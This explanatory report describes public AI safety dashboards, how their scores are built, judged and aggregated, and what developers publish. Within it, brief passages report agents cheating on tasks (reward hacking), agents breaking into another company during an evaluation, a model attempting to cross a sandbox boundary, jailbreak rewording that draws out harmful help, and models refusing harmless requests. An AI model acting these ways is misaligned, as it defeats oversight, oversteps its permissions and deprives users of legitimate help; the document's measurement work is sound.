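# Public dashboards of AI safety evidence and what outsiders can check

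## What is a public dashboard of AI safety evidence?

A public dashboard of AI safety evidence is an open web page, updated over time, that collects material on the safety of several AI systems or companies in one format. Safety evidence is anything published to support or test a claim that an AI system is safe, such as test results, incident records, company policies or audit findings. AI developers run some of these pages, while nonprofits, academic researchers and testing firms run others. Their readers include journalists, policy analysts and companies choosing a model.

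### One row of one dashboard

The Systemic Risk Index, which went online in September 2026, sorts its tests under four risks taken from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of them is cyber offence, meaning help with cyber-attacks that would otherwise be too sophisticated or too large to mount. Each developer gets a score out of 100, where higher is safer, and a letter between F− and A+. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, give the following results for cyber offence, which the dashboard shows side by side in one row:

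| Developer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.3 | B |
| xAI | 71.2 | B |
| OpenAI | 67.9 | B |
| Z.ai | 61.1 | B− |
| Google | 52.3 | C |
| Alibaba | 47.8 | C |
| Meta | 34.3 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 23.5 | D− |
| Mistral | 10.2 | F |

A company choosing between Anthropic's and Mistral's models would need much more information than the row contains before relying on the gap between B and F. It would first need to know which models the researchers tested. Anthropic's B summarises results for two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 18 models in the index do not include Claude Opus 5, a larger model that Anthropic was already selling, so the grade is of very little use to a buyer of Opus.

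The buyer would also want to know what the test consisted of. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections work. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (called items) with a scoring rule, so that different systems are tested on the same items. The Systemic Risk Index draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

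Safety benchmarks score refusals differently, and the difference is easy to overlook. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a Stanford project that tests language models, gives the example of an item that asks how to "kill a docker process". This is an ordinary software request, so a model that refuses it has made a mistake. On other benchmarks, a refusal is always the right answer. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

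A dashboard's scores also depend on how it combines results. In the Systemic Risk Index, the two Claude models average 87.9 and 89.9 across all four risks. Both drop to about 73 when each item is scored by its lowest result across several rewordings and settings. Anthropic's overall grade in the same display is based on a score of 73.5, which is close to those lower figures. A reader who took that score for an average would misjudge it.

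Mistral's F is also hard to interpret because the index mainly scores propensity (what a system tends to do when someone asks it or leaves it to act) rather than capability (what it is able to do). A model that helps every would-be attacker but writes poor code may be less dangerous than one that refuses nine times in ten but does expert work the tenth time. Emmerson and colleagues added a slider that lets readers give capability more weight, and they report that moving it can substantially change the order of the models.

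A cyber score also depends on which safeguards were running during the test. Safeguards are protections within or around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding a classifier (a separate program that screens inputs and outputs). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model with Anthropic's models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch by the consultancy Futurum Group, the Claude scores came from Mythos, which has the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 but runs with fewer safety classifiers. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote. The scores may be accurate for Mythos, but customers of Fable 5.1 use a more heavily protected product, which probably refuses more of these tasks.

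Readers who want such details usually have to go to the system card (some developers call it a model card), the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The tests are often set by a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two models released in 2025, OpenAI ran the tests that its framework calls for and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. The group determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement. OpenAI set these thresholds itself. A judgement about whether a model has reached one is hard to convert into a letter grade, and readers cannot tell from a B for cyber offence whether the model is above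 or below the threshold.

### Claim, evidence and display

When a developer releases a model, it claims, at least implicitly, that the model is safe enough to release. The evidence is any test, record or audit that bears on whether that claim is true. The display is how the evidence is presented to readers, for instance as a letter grade, a coloured cell or a ranked list. The distinction matters because a clear chart can present the results of a poor test, and readers may never see a careful one if it is reported only in an appendix.

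In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI makes a fairly typical claim, that Astra "is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. (An aligned model acts as its developer and users intend.) OpenAI supports this with a new suite of alignment evaluations, in which it found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. If the tests are sound, they support the comparison, but they do not show that Astra is safe to release, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be safe enough. To show that, OpenAI also needs a standard to compare the results against and a reason to think the standard is high enough.

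Companies sometimes publish a safety claim before the evidence for it. In an update ahead of Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation. OpenAI said it would give further details of the safety testing in the system card at launch. Until then, outsiders had little to judge the claim by except the company's word and its track record.

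Dashboards often present evidence without claiming that a model is safe. Emmerson and colleagues state that they do not intend their page to certify any model or provider as safe or compliant. Kaiyom and colleagues write that HELM Safety cannot designate models as safe because its tests do not cover every risk, and they expect even the best performers to behave unsafely at times. A reader who takes a B grade to mean that regulators or researchers have approved the model is inferring something the testers did not claim.

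### Four kinds of dashboard

**Developers' own pages** collect what a company publishes about its products. In late November 2026, for example, the updates listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* hub included system cards for GPT-6 Cyber and for an image generator, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra attached to the GPT-6 Astra card, and a dated addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card. The developer has access to everything about its models, including versions that nobody outside can use, and it decides what goes on the page.

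**Outside test results** come from an organisation that runs its own evaluations on other companies' models. Gray Swan, an AI security firm that also tests models privately for developers, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has a separate report on each of 78 models. Gray Swan (2026) states in its launch announcement of 1 December that it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings. It publishes the results but keeps the benchmark items private so that they do not end up in developers' training data. The Systemic Risk Index also belongs in this group because its grades summarise how models responded, even though they appear beside company names.

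**Graded report cards** assess the conduct of companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses an independent panel of reviewers and a set of indicators. The 2025 edition graded companies on domains such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that no company scored above a C+ in the 2026 edition. The Systemic Risk Index also uses letter grades, but a C+ in the *AI Safety Index* can reflect a missing policy or poor disclosure as much as a model's behavior.

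**Logs of changes or incidents** record events by date and usually give no score. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks technology companies' policy documents, keeps a version history of OpenAI's main safety page. ConductAtlas (2026) captured a revision on 5 September and lists an earlier change on 19 August. One of its before-and-after comparisons shows that OpenAI removed several linked system cards and technical reports from the page's resource list and added a "Load more" button. ConductAtlas rated the edit as low severity, and quite possibly readers could still find the documents by pressing the button. The log is useful because it preserves the earlier version, which the current page no longer shows. Incident logs keep a similar record of accidents and misuse.

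A single website can combine several of these, but distinguishing them helps a reader see who produced the evidence and whether it is about a model, a company's behaviour or a document.

### Why they appeared

System cards are long, and each describes a model at its launch. Developers now change models and their safeguards after launch, so a reader who wants the current state of one product may need the original card and several addenda. In May 2025, OpenAI partly addressed this problem with a web page called the safety evaluations hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the hub would provide ongoing updates, while system cards outlined safety measures only at launch.

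The results of outside testing were hard to compare because each developer picked its own tests. In November 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues complained that developers who reported safety evaluations generally used a "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic set" of benchmarks. They cited a survey by Röttger and colleagues, which found that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate the leading models as of March 2024.

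The independent work of that period was hard to use for other reasons. The UK's AI Safety Institute published results for five language models without disclosing which five. METR, Apollo Research and other third-party evaluators (organisations other than the developer that test a model or examine its evidence) had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but the wider research community could not corroborate their findings. HELM Safety was an attempt to run the same five benchmarks on 24 models and publish all the results.

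That was two years ago. Outsiders now publish far more, but the complaint persists. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the launch of the Frontier Hazard Tracker, described most public data on model safety as coming from developers' own testing.

### The case for dashboards, and a standing objection

The most obvious benefit of a dashboard is that it lets readers compare models. Gray Swan's test for reward hacking measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. iAfrica reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If each company had used a different test and published the result in its own system card, nobody could have trusted a gap of that size.

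A one-off document also doesn't track results over time. On the same test, Gray Swan gives a rate of 8.0% for a later Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer who had ruled out Google because of the earlier figure would want to know that, as would anyone inclined to rank Google as a single entry. The drop does not by itself show that Google's methods improved, because the two models differ in more than age.

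Supporters also hope for public pressure. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, wants the tracker to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety because customers and rivals can see the numbers. He is thinking partly of firms that download an open-weight model (one whose developer releases the trained parameters) and host it themselves, because they have to rely on whatever good behaviour the model has by default.

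The standing objection to these dashboards predates all of them. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limits to the belief that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The paper is about algorithms in general, but several of the limits apply to dashboards with little change. Exposure may have no effect on an organisation powerful enough to withstand it. Disclosing a great deal can bury the one document that matters, by accident or on purpose. Publication also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and judge its importance, as though they all had the time and training. Because computer systems change, even a complete release of code and data would give only a snapshot.

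Ananny and Crawford's deeper point is that an algorithmic system includes the code and the people and institutions around it, and that nobody can understand the system by looking inside one component. A reader who could inspect every item, answer and mark behind Anthropic's 73.3 in the cyber row would know a lot about how two models responded to a set of test prompts. That reader would still not know who uses those models, what Anthropic's monitoring catches, or what the company would do if it caught something. Ananny and Crawford want anyone who demands transparency to say what it is meant to achieve and who has the power to act on it. They do not argue that companies should keep their systems secret.

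Defenders of dashboards can accept much of this. In the launch announcement, Nick Winter, who heads Gray Swan's safety work with the leading AI developers, asks for evidence that people can examine and challenge, not just look at. But somebody has to challenge it, as Kemper and Kolkman (2019) stress in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*: "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

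## How is a safety score on a dashboard made?

Anyone who wants to challenge a grade has to know how the researchers arrived at it. The Systemic Risk Index is a good example because Emmerson and colleagues published their code, data and results along with the grades. To get from test questions to letter grades, they made a series of choices, some of which affect which company scores higher.

### From a legal category to a test item

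The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks. It does not specify which tests count as evidence. Developers can comply by following the code of practice or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), demonstrate compliance by other means. The code covers cyber offence and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. It also covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

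No benchmark measures anything that broad, so the researchers used the MIT Risk Repository, a database of risks from AI, to link benchmarks to specific harms and those harms to the four risks. They then kept the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, removed near-duplicate items, and shortened the larger benchmarks so that no single source would dominate. This left 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks.

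Some of the links are easy to accept. Under cyber offence, one benchmark measures whether a model agrees to take on cybercrime and fraud jobs. The links under harmful manipulation are looser. In one test, the model is asked who a nationality's role models are and scores lower if its list leans towards figures from autocratic regimes. Another measures the model's agreement with statements from a mid-century scale of authoritarian personality. A model with authoritarian leanings might influence a lot of users, but having those leanings is not the same as the strategic distortion that the code describes. Emmerson and colleagues accept that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks give the strongest evidence.

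The expanded dashboard shows 20 rows of tests, one more than the paper's count of benchmarks. Three of the rows are diagnostic and don't affect the grade. One of these consists of legitimate security questions, and refusing to answer counts as a mistake. Anthropic has the lowest score on it, at 54.6, and Mistral the highest, at 98.8. Excluding xAI, the ranking of the other eight companies is the exact reverse of their ranking on cyber offence. A high cyber grade therefore seems to partly reflect a general reluctance to discuss security. The researchers left this test out of the grade because it doesn't measure the risk in question, and they note that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence.

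### Running each item several ways

The researchers first ran every benchmark item as published. They kept these results for comparison but left them out of the score, because public benchmarks can end up in training data. A model trained on an item may have learned to refuse that wording but still help with the same request when it is rephrased.

They then altered each item in four ways. They reworded the request, made it more formal or more casual, reframed it with a template, and added a follow-up asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they placed the request in a simulated job, with standing instructions for the model, invented documents and earlier messages, and some pressure to complete the task. A separate language model, Hermes 4 70B, wrote the paraphrases, the formal and casual versions, and the job scenarios. They chose it partly because it rarely refuses, and a more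 cautious model would probably decline to rewrite many of the items.

Rewording the original items changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points. The scenarios had a larger effect, in both directions. Mistral Medium 3.5 fell from 57.1 on the reworded items to 38.9 in the scenarios, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 86.7 to 93.2. Eight of the 18 models scored higher in the scenarios. Perhaps the extra context made the harm easier to detect. The models may also have detected an artificial set-up and responded more cautiously, which is one of the problems the scenarios were supposed to reduce. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

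### Marking the answers

Software scores multiple-choice questions, and others with a fixed pattern, using the benchmark's own rule. Free-form answers have to be read, and 18 models answering several versions of each item produce far too many for people to grade. The researchers used two model judges (language models that grade another model's answers), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which independently applied the benchmark's marking criteria.

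Simpler methods can fail badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) also tried a program that searches answers for set phrases. It labelled fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe and missed most of those that their model judge had labelled unsafe.

A model judge still has to be checked against people, and the usual measure is Cohen's kappa. Simple agreement is misleading when most answers are safe, because two judges who called everything safe would agree every time. Kappa corrects for this:

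κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues had two model judges mark the same 250 answers. One flagged 21 as unsafe and the other flagged 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the answers. Because both judges flagged so few, they would have agreed on about 85.3% by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. The counts also imply that both judges flagged only 14 of the 26 answers that at least one of them considered unsafe, so they agreed much less about which answers were unsafe than the 95.2% suggests.

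For the Systemic Risk Index, two people marked a random sample of answers without seeing the model judges' marks. This table gives the kappas, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Risk | GPT-5.6 Luna and humans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and humans | Between the two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0.84 (15) | 1.00 (5) | 0.84 (15) |
| Cyber offence | 0.89 (25) | 0.84 (25) | 0.78 (25) |
| Loss of control | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 (5) |
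| Harmful manipulation | 0.66 (50) | 0.71 (49) | 0.79 (50) |
| All | 0.78 (95) | 0.79 (83) | 0.82 (95) |

The bottom row is encouraging. People also disagree about what counts as harmful help, so 0.78 and 0.79 should be compared with 0.82 rather than 1. But the sample is small. If the marks were simple passes and fails, split evenly, a kappa of 0.78 from 95 answers would have a margin of error of about 0.13. The perfect scores for loss of control come from four or five answers, so they show very little.

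Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to mark 12 of the sampled answers, ten of which were about CBRN weapons. Refusals like these mean that the most hazardous answers, where a mistake would matter most, get the least checking.

Small checks like this are normal in the field. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, used 80 examples and three human annotators, and reports kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 between judges and humans. The Index has a much larger comparison between the two model judges, which had a kappa of 0.83 on 12,039 answers. It is therefore unlikely that one judge was marking erratically, but both could still make the same mistakes.

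The lower figures for manipulation fit other evidence that model judges are better at some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six model judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages. The judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence, and generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judge's instructions matter too. In a study of software design, *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgements raised a judge's agreement with humans from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48.

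### Judges from the companies in the ranking

Anthropic and OpenAI, which hold the top two places in the ranking, also made the two judges. The judges are not among the 18 models, so they don't mark their own answers, but they do mark answers from closely related models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much model judges favour their own answers and those of related models. They used tests that software can check, so they knew the correct mark. Among answers that had failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures. The ratio for GPT-5 was about 20, but its mistakes were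 rare, as it gave the correct mark 97% of the time. The results were similar when judges marked models from their own family.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear sign of self-preference on an instruction-following benchmark or a medical one. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift a model's score on the medical benchmark by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

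Studies also conflict on whether judges favor models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), as in the Index, judges never score their own outputs. The paper cites earlier work that still found family bias after adjusting for answer quality. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of family bias among its judges.

A shift of 10 points, the most that Pombal and colleagues found on the medical benchmark, would be larger than OpenAI's 7.9-point lead over xAI, but it could not explain Anthropic's lead of almost 40 points over Meta. Because the Index's data are public, outsiders could have a model from a company outside the ranking mark the same answers again and see whether the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI fall relative to the others. As a precaution, Zhou and colleagues chose a judge from a company whose models they were not testing. Artificial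 Analysis uses a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for one of its benchmarks to reduce bias towards any one family.

### Average or worst case

After marking, each item has a score for every altered version. Averaging is the obvious way to combine these scores. The alternative, worst-case aggregation, gives each item the lowest score the model received on any version of it, then averages over the items.

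A model's average and worst-case scores can be far apart. Suppose two models each answer five items in five versions, for 25 questions in total. The first model fails one version of every item. The second fails all five versions of one item and passes everything else. Both average 80. If each item is scored by its worst version, the first model scores 0 and the second still scores 80.

Something similar happens with real models in the Index. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B are almost level on average:

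| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |

Scores fall by 14 to 37 points across all 18 models. Llama's score falls the most, which suggests that its failures are spread over many items. Gemma's failures are more concentrated, so it responds safely on more items however the request is presented.

The worst case is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants harmful help can reword a request until a version gets through. The average is closer to what happens when someone makes one harmful request and gives up if the model refuses.

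The researchers also made a less visible choice to give the scenarios as much weight as all four kinds of rewording together. They average each group separately and then take the midpoint of the two averages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which does badly in the scenarios, averages 60.3 under this method. It would average about 65.5 if all five versions counted equally.

### A minimum falls with every extra attempt

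Worst-case scores depend on how many versions of each item the tester tries. Suppose a model passes each version 90% of the time and the results are independent. The chance that it passes all five versions of an item is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten versions, the chance is 35%, so the same model's worst-case score is 24 points lower. Worst-case scores from two dashboards are comparable only if both tried the same number and kinds of versions.

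In practice, the results for different versions of a request are not independent. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on 370 harmful requests in five forms, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question. If the forms had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests, depending on the model, would have produced an unsafe answer at least once. The actual figures were between 12% and 28%, because the same requests tended to produce unsafe answers in several forms.

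They also checked whether the extra failures came from chance. Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the lowest of five results might be low only by chance. The researchers ran the original wording five times on two of the models, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The text of the answers often changed but the verdict never did, so the extra failures on reworded requests were very likely due to the wording.

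The effect was substantial for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help on 14.9% of the original requests, and on 27.8% when a failure in any of the five forms counted. The most dangerous form varied by model, and when an individual form had a statistically significant effect, it usually made the model safer. On average, testing one form found 53% of the failures found by testing all five, and testing three found 85%.

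This result does not apply to every dashboard, since not all testers set the temperature to zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models frequently alternated between refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt, depending on the temperature and the random seed. A dashboard that reports a minimum could also report the minimum over repeated runs of the original wording, so that readers could see how much of the fall was due to chance.

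Models are also inconsistent on harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues also reworded 250 harmless prompts and found that models refused 6% to 18% of them, depending on the model, after answering the original versions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often answer a question correctly and then fail on a rephrased version, or the reverse. A low worst-case score may therefore reflect general inconsistency as well as gaps in safety training.

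### Did the rewrites keep the harm?

The worst case is informative only if every version tests the same thing. To check this, one person compared 96 rewritten items with their originals and judged that 80 of them (83%) tested the same underlying harm. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%, and a second rater might have disagreed with the first.

Manipulation had the lowest pass rate, with 16 of 24 rewrites (67%) keeping the harm. All eight job scenarios in that group passed, but only eight of the 16 paraphrases and changes of register did. The check did not cover the template that reframes a request or the follow-up that asks the model to reconsider.

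A faulty rewrite distorts a worst-case score more than an average, because one bad version out of five can decide the whole item's result. If the rewriting model accidentally made a request milder, a model that sensibly helped with it could fail the item. Manipulation is the lowest-scoring risk for seven of the nine companies, and some of those low scores may come from the rewrites rather than the models' behavior.

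Zhou and colleagues tested for this by having their judge rate whether each reworded request kept the original intent, then recalculating the worst case using only those that did. The unsafe rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change. To do the same for the Index, someone would have to rate all the rewrites, not just 96.

### Adding capability

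The scores so far reflect propensity only. The dashboard's capability slider adjusts them with this formula:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

In the formula, s is the safety score and c is the model's capability score, both out of 100. The weight w is the slider's position, from 0 to 1. Capability has no effect when w = 0 and is the only factor when w = 1, where the least capable model gets the best score. In between, the result is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the two quantities instead of adding them, so a low value for either one sharply lowers the result.

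In an invented example, model A is fairly safe and fairly capable, with safety s = 80 and capability c = 50. Model B is less safe and much less capable, with s = 60 and c = 20.

| Weight on capability (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.25 | 71.1 | 64.5 |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| 0.75 | 56.2 | 74.4 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 80.0 |

Model A leads until the weight w reaches about 0.38, and Model B leads after that, even though the test results don't change. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 16 said they understood how changing the weight affects the ranking, but someone can understand this without knowing which weight to choose.

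The formula gives a strange result for a model that never helps with anything harmful (s = 100) and is as capable as the scale allows (c = 100). For any weight above zero, the model scores 0, the same as an equally capable model that always helps. One could reasonably defend this result because no test proves a model will never help, and a very capable model becomes dangerous as soon as somebody gets around its safeguards. But this defence treats capability as a danger in itself, and not only as something that makes harmful behaviour worse.

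The capability figure also has problems. It comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Coding ability has some bearing on cyber-attacks, but skill at office work is much weaker evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The figure can also change without any change in the models. According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index used harder tests, and top models scored 50 or below on it after reaching 73 on the previous version. For a model with a safety score of 80 and w set at 0.5, a move from c = 73 to c = 50 would raise the combined score from 46.5 to 63.2, so the model would appear much safer because another organization had made its tests harder. Smaller revisions are frequent. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that upgrading its grader models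 had slightly raised scores, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) added two evaluations and dropped another that top models had saturated. Emmerson and colleagues used version 4.3, but version 5.0.1 was in use by late November.

Keeping capability and safety measurements separate might avoid some of this. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, from a European Commission collection of outside studies, proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. With separate triggers, a reader could see whether a model was capable, unsafe or both, which a single blended number doesn't show.

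### From four risks to one letter

The headline grade is a plain average of the four risk scores. Anthropic has 85.7 for CBRN, 73.3 for cyber offence, 75.4 for loss of control and 59.8 for manipulation. The mean is 73.55, which matches the dashboard's 73.5, allowing for rounding. Each risk score is also a plain average of the tests under it.

Equal weights for the four risks look neutral, but there are very different numbers of tests under each:

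| Risk | Tests that count | Share of the headline per test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% |
| CBRN | 2 | 12.5% |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 8.3% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 2.3% |

A single set of multiple-choice questions, about whether a model wants power, resources or survival and whose side it would take, makes up a quarter of every company's grade. That is 11 times the share of any one manipulation test. (Benchmarks for loss of control are scarce, so this is partly a gap in what the researchers had to work with.)

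The weights can change which of two companies with close scores ranks higher. On the dashboard, xAI scores 59.6 and Z.ai 59.3. If each of the 17 tests counted equally, Z.ai would lead by 53.1 to 50.6, and Anthropic would drop from 73.5 to 66.2. Equal weighting is no more neutral, since manipulation would then make up almost two-thirds of the total, and neither method would suit someone who worries mostly about biological weapons.

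Averages within a risk can also hide where companies differ. On the CBRN test of direct requests for harmful help, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and Google all score between 94 and 98. On the test with more specific requests, Anthropic scores 77.0, xAI 35.4 and Google 24.6. The combined scores for these three are 85.7, 65.4 and 60.9, a moderate gap that comes from the second test. Readers can see the separate test scores by expanding the row.

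The last step converts the number into one of fifteen grades. The displayed grades fit bands of equal width, a little under 7 points each, with one boundary at about 73.3, so Anthropic gets a B+ overall for 73.5 and a B in cyber offence for 73.3. Differences that small mean very little, since the worst-case score for Alibaba's only model in the Index is 49.3 in the paper's table of models and 48.3 in the picture of the dashboard. Google's 50.9 earns a C, a higher grade than many schools would give for that score.

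An older index from EuroSafeAI, the group behind the Systemic Risk Index, shows how much these choices matter together. It graded models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions, and used four letter grades instead of fifteen. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026), which describes its scores as preliminary, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 points and a B. An earlier copy of the page gave Llama 4 Maverick 78, also a B. In the worst-case view of the September index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 30.8 and Llama 4 Maverick 32.6, and both would get a D. Switching to the average raises them to 60.3 and 60.7, just enough for a B−.

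## What do AI developers publish about the safety of their own models?

Emmerson and colleagues could test only models that were already available to outsiders. Developers can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off, so on some questions they are the only people with results. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a selection of these results on a public page that is much shorter than the system cards it draws on.

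### OpenAI's hub

OpenAI opened its hub on 14 May 2025 with four families of tests, all of them on text. In OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), the company describes them roughly like this:

| Family | What OpenAI measures |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Whether a model avoids producing content that breaks OpenAI's policies, and whether it still answers harmless requests |
| Jailbreaks | Whether it holds up against prompts designed to get around its safety training |
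| Hallucinations | How often it gives correct and false answers to factual questions, without access to the web |
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether it follows the higher-priority instruction when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things |

One of OpenAI's jailbreak scores measures how safe a model is against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt in StrongReject, an academic benchmark. This is stricter than averaging over all techniques, but milder than taking the single lowest score, as the Systemic Risk Index does.

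None of the four families measures how capable a model is in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, the areas where OpenAI sets its "High" thresholds. Those results go into the system cards and assessments under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for safety. OpenAI described the hub as a snapshot of a subset of its tests and told readers to consider it alongside the longer documents. Someone who read only the hub would have learned very little about why OpenAI thought a model was safe to release, though a fair amount about how ChatGPT handles hateful or illicit requests.

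OpenAI revised its safety evaluations hub after launch. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an independent tutorial, describes a version that includes Production Benchmarks, a newer set of long conversations that was not in the launch version. In October 2025, OpenAI still listed the hub among its transparency measures.

By late 2026, OpenAI was posting results for its current models separately, in the system cards and addenda on its *Deployment safety* page. To compare models, a reader has to open several documents and check that the tests match. OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5.6 system card that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in earlier cards.

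### Anthropic's hub

Anthropic (2025) launched its Transparency Hub in February 2025, a few months before OpenAI's. Anthropic's hub has summaries of individual models, figures on how the company enforces its rules, and a list of voluntary commitments.

Anthropic's enforcement figures cover banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, government requests for data, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. They provide evidence about real users, which benchmarks can't, but they are hard to interpret. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. The share of appeals that succeed is probably more informative because it gives some idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake, though not everyone who is wrongly banned will appeal. OpenAI also publishes transparency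 reports on moderation and data requests. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains that the company finds violations with automated classifiers, comparisons against known illegal files, user reports and human review.

Anthropic created its commitments pages partly to answer, in one place, overlapping requests for disclosure from governments and international bodies. In an April report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects such disclosures from AI developers, Anthropic (2025) referred readers to its own hub in answer to 36 of the 39 questions. Asked which of several kinds of information it makes public, including red-teaming results (from testers who try to make a model misbehave) and assessments of risks to human rights, Anthropic replied that it publishes all of them. Readers who consult the OECD report for a separate account of Anthropic's practices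 are therefore sent back to Anthropic's website, where the company can revise its answers after the report's date.

### What a model summary leaves out

The current edition of Anthropic's model summaries is dated 2 October (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says that each summary covers selected evaluations and that the system card contains the complete published results. The selection varies by model. The Claude Sonnet 5.5 summary features tests of political even-handedness and honesty. The Claude Haiku 5.5 summary features election questions and resistance to attackers, and the Claude Opus 5.5 summary features conversations about disordered eating and attempts to escape from a sandbox (a walled-off computer environment). These summaries also have a section on the catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

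The summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, includes some unflattering results. On requests that could reinforce disordered eating, the model responded harmlessly 95.64% of the time through the API (the service developers use to build products on Claude), slightly less often than its predecessor (96.89%). It was also more likely to judge a user's body in a photo they shared, for example by saying whether their waist was slim enough for modelling. It tried to cross a sandbox boundary in 1.5% of test cases, all of which Anthropic rated as low severity.

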